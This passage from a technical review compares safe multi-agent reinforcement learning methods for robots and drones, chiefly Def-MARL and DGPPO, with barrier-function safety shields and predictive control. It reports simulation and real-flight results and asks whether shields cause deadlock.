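In the example above, robot A needs a limit of 7. Suppose robot B is in open space, where any limit is safe, so its own limit would be the lowest value it considers, say 0. Both robots then use 7. If they both used 0, the policy would act as if almost no budget were left and take A too close to the obstacle.

The theorem behind this step shows that the largest individual answer equals the one a central computer would find. Let $z^*$ be the smallest limit that keeps the whole team safe. Every agent is safe under $z^*$, so no agent's own answer can be higher than $z^*$. The paper proves that raising the limit above an agent's own answer does not make that agent less safe. All agents are therefore safe under the largest answer, so it cannot be lower than $z^*$. A further lemma shows that the smallest safe limit leads to the lowest-cost safe policy, so the agents don't have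 to estimate the team's cost while operating. The theorem assumes that no two limits lead to the same cost. This assumption fails when there are only a few possible plans, as at the crossing, because many limits then lead to the same plan.

In practice the agents rely on predictions that can be wrong, so they require a predicted margin slightly above zero. In a task where three agents spread out along a line, raising the required margin from zero to its maximum increased the safety rate from 93.4 to 100 per cent and the cost from 0.102 to 0.127. Safety therefore still trades off against cost, although one setting worked for all the tasks.

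The results also depend on the range of $z$ used in training. In another task, cutting the maximum $z$ to a quarter of its value lowered the safety rate from 99.0 to 93.8 per cent, because the right limit was sometimes outside the range. Doubling the maximum raised the cost from 0.162 to 0.228.

### Results in simulation

Zhang and colleagues compared Def-MARL with penalties and multipliers on eight tasks. In six, three agents moved on a plane, and in the other two, each agent controlled some of the joints of a simulated running robot. They trained each method three times and tested each trained policy from 32 starting positions. Def-MARL had the best combination of task performance and safety on every task. It was about as safe as the most cautious alternatives and performed the tasks about as well as the riskiest ones. No other method did well on all the tasks with a single setting.

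On the six two-dimensional tasks, between 97.9 and 99.0 per cent of Def-MARL's agents stayed safe for the whole run. The agents did not exchange their values of $z$ in these tests, so the theorem did not apply. Exchanging them changed the safety rates by at most 1.1 percentage points, sometimes up and sometimes down. With 512 agents, the exchange raised the rate from 99.5 to 99.9 per cent.

The policy that controlled those 512 agents had trained with eight, but the larger team had proportionally more space. Training could use at most 16 agents because the cost network has to process the whole team at once, and larger teams exceeded the graphics card's memory.

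### Drones that stall without a shield

The researchers also flew small drones through a real corridor to compare Def-MARL with model predictive control. A predictive controller uses a model of the drones' motion to plan several steps ahead, carries out the start of the plan and then plans again. The researchers tested each method with three drones from 16 starting positions, and counted a flight as a success if the drones covered all the goals and stayed safe throughout.

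| Method | Goals assigned beforehand | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Def-MARL | No | 100% |
| Central predictive control | No | 0% |
| Central predictive control | Yes | 87.5% |
| Decentralised predictive control | Yes | 62.5% |

The central controller minimised the same team cost as Def-MARL, but it never succeeded without assigned goals. It sent only the drone closest to the goals. The cost counts only the nearest drone to each goal, so a small movement by any other drone doesn't change the cost, and the controller's search method only finds improvements close to its current plan. Assigning the goals mostly fixed this, but a drone still sometimes got stuck behind the corridor.

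The decentralised controller failed for another reason. Each drone assumed that the others would keep a constant velocity, and when they didn't, the drones came closer than the minimum distance. The planning problem then had no solution, and the drones could not reach their goals.

In the second task, two drones had to keep a moving target in view while staying out of a zone around it. Obstacles could block the view, so a single drone could not do the job alone. The Def-MARL drones took turns watching and lost sight of the target for 85.5 time steps on average, compared with 206 under central control and 251 under decentralised control. The central controller moved only the nearer drone. The decentralised controller sent both drones after the target, and both stayed safe in only 7 of 16 flights.

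These results make it harder to attribute every standstill to shields. The central controller had no shield and optimised the team's own objective, but its drones still stopped short of their goals. They were not in deadlock under Grover and colleagues' test, because their controller was not commanding them to move. To an observer, they would look the same as deadlocked drones.

The results are weaker evidence that Def-MARL is better than a shield, since the paper includes no shielded policy. The comparison with predictive control is also small, so the difference between 16 successes and 14 could easily be chance, and even 16 out of 16 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 17 per cent. Def-MARL succeeded in nine further flights with seven drones in the same corridor. It had also been trained at length on each task in simulation, whereas the predictive controllers had to plan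 during the flight, though they had a model of the drones' motion.

The learned policy also lacks the shield's guarantee. In theory, Def-MARL is safe if training finds the exact optimum, but in practice training does not find it. A safety rate of 98 per cent means one agent in fifty breaks the rule at some point. The paper leaves noise, disturbances and communication delays to future work.

### Learning a barrier function together with the policy

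DGPPO, from Zhang and colleagues' discrete-time paper, keeps the barrier function but drops the filter. The earlier GCBF methods needed a nominal controller that already headed for the goal, and GCBF+ gets stuck where that controller does. DGPPO needs neither a nominal controller nor a model of how the agents move. It simultaneously learns a policy that minimises the team's cost and a barrier function that constrains the policy.

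The barrier function comes from the policy itself. For any state $x$, let $M(x)$ be the smallest safety margin that will occur from then on if the agents follow their current policy. The barrier condition for a system that moves in steps is

$$M(x^{k+1}) \ge (1-a)\,M(x^k),$$

where $a$ is between 0 and 1. With $a = 0.3$, the value used in the experiments, a margin of 1 metre may shrink to 0.7 in the next step and 0.49 in the one after.

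The current policy always meets this condition wherever $M$ is zero or positive. As a run goes on, fewer future states remain, so the smallest margin among them can stay the same or rise but never fall. This means that $M$ is a valid barrier function whatever the policy is, and the algorithm can learn it by watching what happens. Random exploration can still break the condition, and training uses these breaches to decide how to change the policy:

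- If an action met the condition, the algorithm uses it to lower the team's cost.
- If an action broke the condition, the algorithm ignores the cost and only reduces the breach.

The aim is to stop the two kinds of change from interfering with each other, as they do when a penalty adds them together. The proof that they don't interfere assumes the policy has separate parameters for each state, but a neural network shares its parameters among all states. Some interference therefore remains, so the weight on reducing breaches still matters. The researchers double it halfway through training and again three quarters of the way through.

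The paper tests several alternatives to this design. When the algorithm lowered the cost only if the whole team was safe for the whole run, the policy was safe but did the task poorly. When it used the plain safety margin instead of the learned barrier function, the safety rate fell by about 15 per cent. A plain margin does not account for how long an agent needs to brake.

On seven three-agent tasks in three simulators, DGPPO had the lowest cost among the methods with a safety rate near 100 per cent, with the same settings throughout. The tasks included pushing a box from the inside, where contact forces make an ordinary barrier filter hard to build. DGPPO needs twice as much data per update as the baselines because it runs the policy once with random exploration and once without. On one task, doubling the data for the three best baselines helped in some cases and hurt in others. *Safe and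 Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chose DGPPO for drones that carry a load together after comparing it with penalties and multipliers.

A DGPPO policy trained with 8 agents kept a safety rate of 98.5 per cent with 512 agents, again in a proportionally larger space. Zhang and colleagues write that the policy cannot handle crowds much denser than those it was trained in. It is therefore unclear how it would perform in the crowded settings where GCBF+'s reach rate fell and they suspected deadlock.

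### Direct comparisons with shields

In the discrete-time paper's one direct test of the claim about deadlock, Zhang and colleagues placed an agent behind a large obstacle and ran it once with GCBF+ and once with DGPPO. The GCBF+ agent stopped, and the DGPPO agent went round the obstacle. Zhang and colleagues attribute the stop to GCBF+'s lack of look-ahead, whereas DGPPO accounts for the penalty for waiting.

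That explanation fits the analysis of barrier filters, but the test has one scene with one agent and uses a policy trained to imitate a filter around a simple goal-seeking controller. A shield might never have to stop a policy that has learned to go around obstacles.

Shields have done well where researchers trained the policy to work with them. In an eight-drone simulation by Choi and colleagues, the learned method DGPPO let drones come too close, while the researchers' own shielded policy kept them apart. On two single-agent tasks, Oh and colleagues' filtered policy earned at least as much reward as constrained policy optimisation, which builds a safety limit into learning. With a less accurate filter, their policy broke the safety rule, but much less often than the unfiltered methods.

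*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative comparison for teams. In its two-level method, a learned policy gives each agent a temporary target position, and a simple controller proposes an action towards it. A fixed formula then removes the part of that action that would use up the agent's safety margin too fast. This formula is a shield, but it is quicker to compute than a barrier filter because it does not require solving an optimisation problem. The policy trains with the shield on from the beginning.

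They also ran the shield without the learned policy, so the simple controller headed straight for the final goal. An agent succeeds if it reaches its goal and stays safe.

| Task | Safe, shield only | Success, shield only | Safe, with learned targets | Success, with learned targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover a set of goals | 97.6% | 49.2% | 99.8% | 87.3% |
| Reach assigned goals | 98.8% | 71.0% | 99.7% | 71.9% |
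| Form a line | 96.9% | 48.2% | 99.7% | 85.8% |
| Reach assigned goals by steering | 97.2% | 54.7% | 98.6% | 64.7% |
| Simplified drones | 99.6% | 42.9% | 99.8% | 93.7% |
| Crazyflie drones | 98.6% | 94.9% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

With the shield alone, between 4 and 57 per cent of the agents stayed safe without reaching their goals. Guo and colleagues write that agents often got stuck or took poor routes, but they did not count the two separately. On the simplified-drone task, 34 per cent of the agents stayed safe without reaching their goals even with no shield, so the simple controller must have caused some of the failures.

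Learned targets removed most of the shortfall on three tasks without any change to the shield. They made almost no difference on the task with assigned goals, where 28 per cent of the agents still stayed safe without reaching their goals. Some of the gain on the first and third tasks may come from agents dividing the goals better among themselves, not from fewer standstills.

The full method had higher safety and success rates than DGPPO and the penalty and multiplier methods on all six tasks. It also kept its safety rate when the researchers put up to 21 agents into a space where it had trained with three, while the other methods became much less safe. This is evidence against the idea that a team has to give up its shield to cooperate well.

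Another method that combines learning and shielding, HMARL-CBF (2025), did worse than DGPPO on the same set of tasks, according to Guo and colleagues. In HMARL-CBF, a learned policy chooses among skills and a barrier filter carries them out. The shield that Guo and colleagues developed needs a model of how the agents move. Up to 2 per cent of agents using it still broke the safety rule in training, because its guarantee assumes continuous time and full information about the neighbours. Guo and colleagues also consider it poorly suited to tasks where agents push or carry objects, which DGPPO has handled in simulation.
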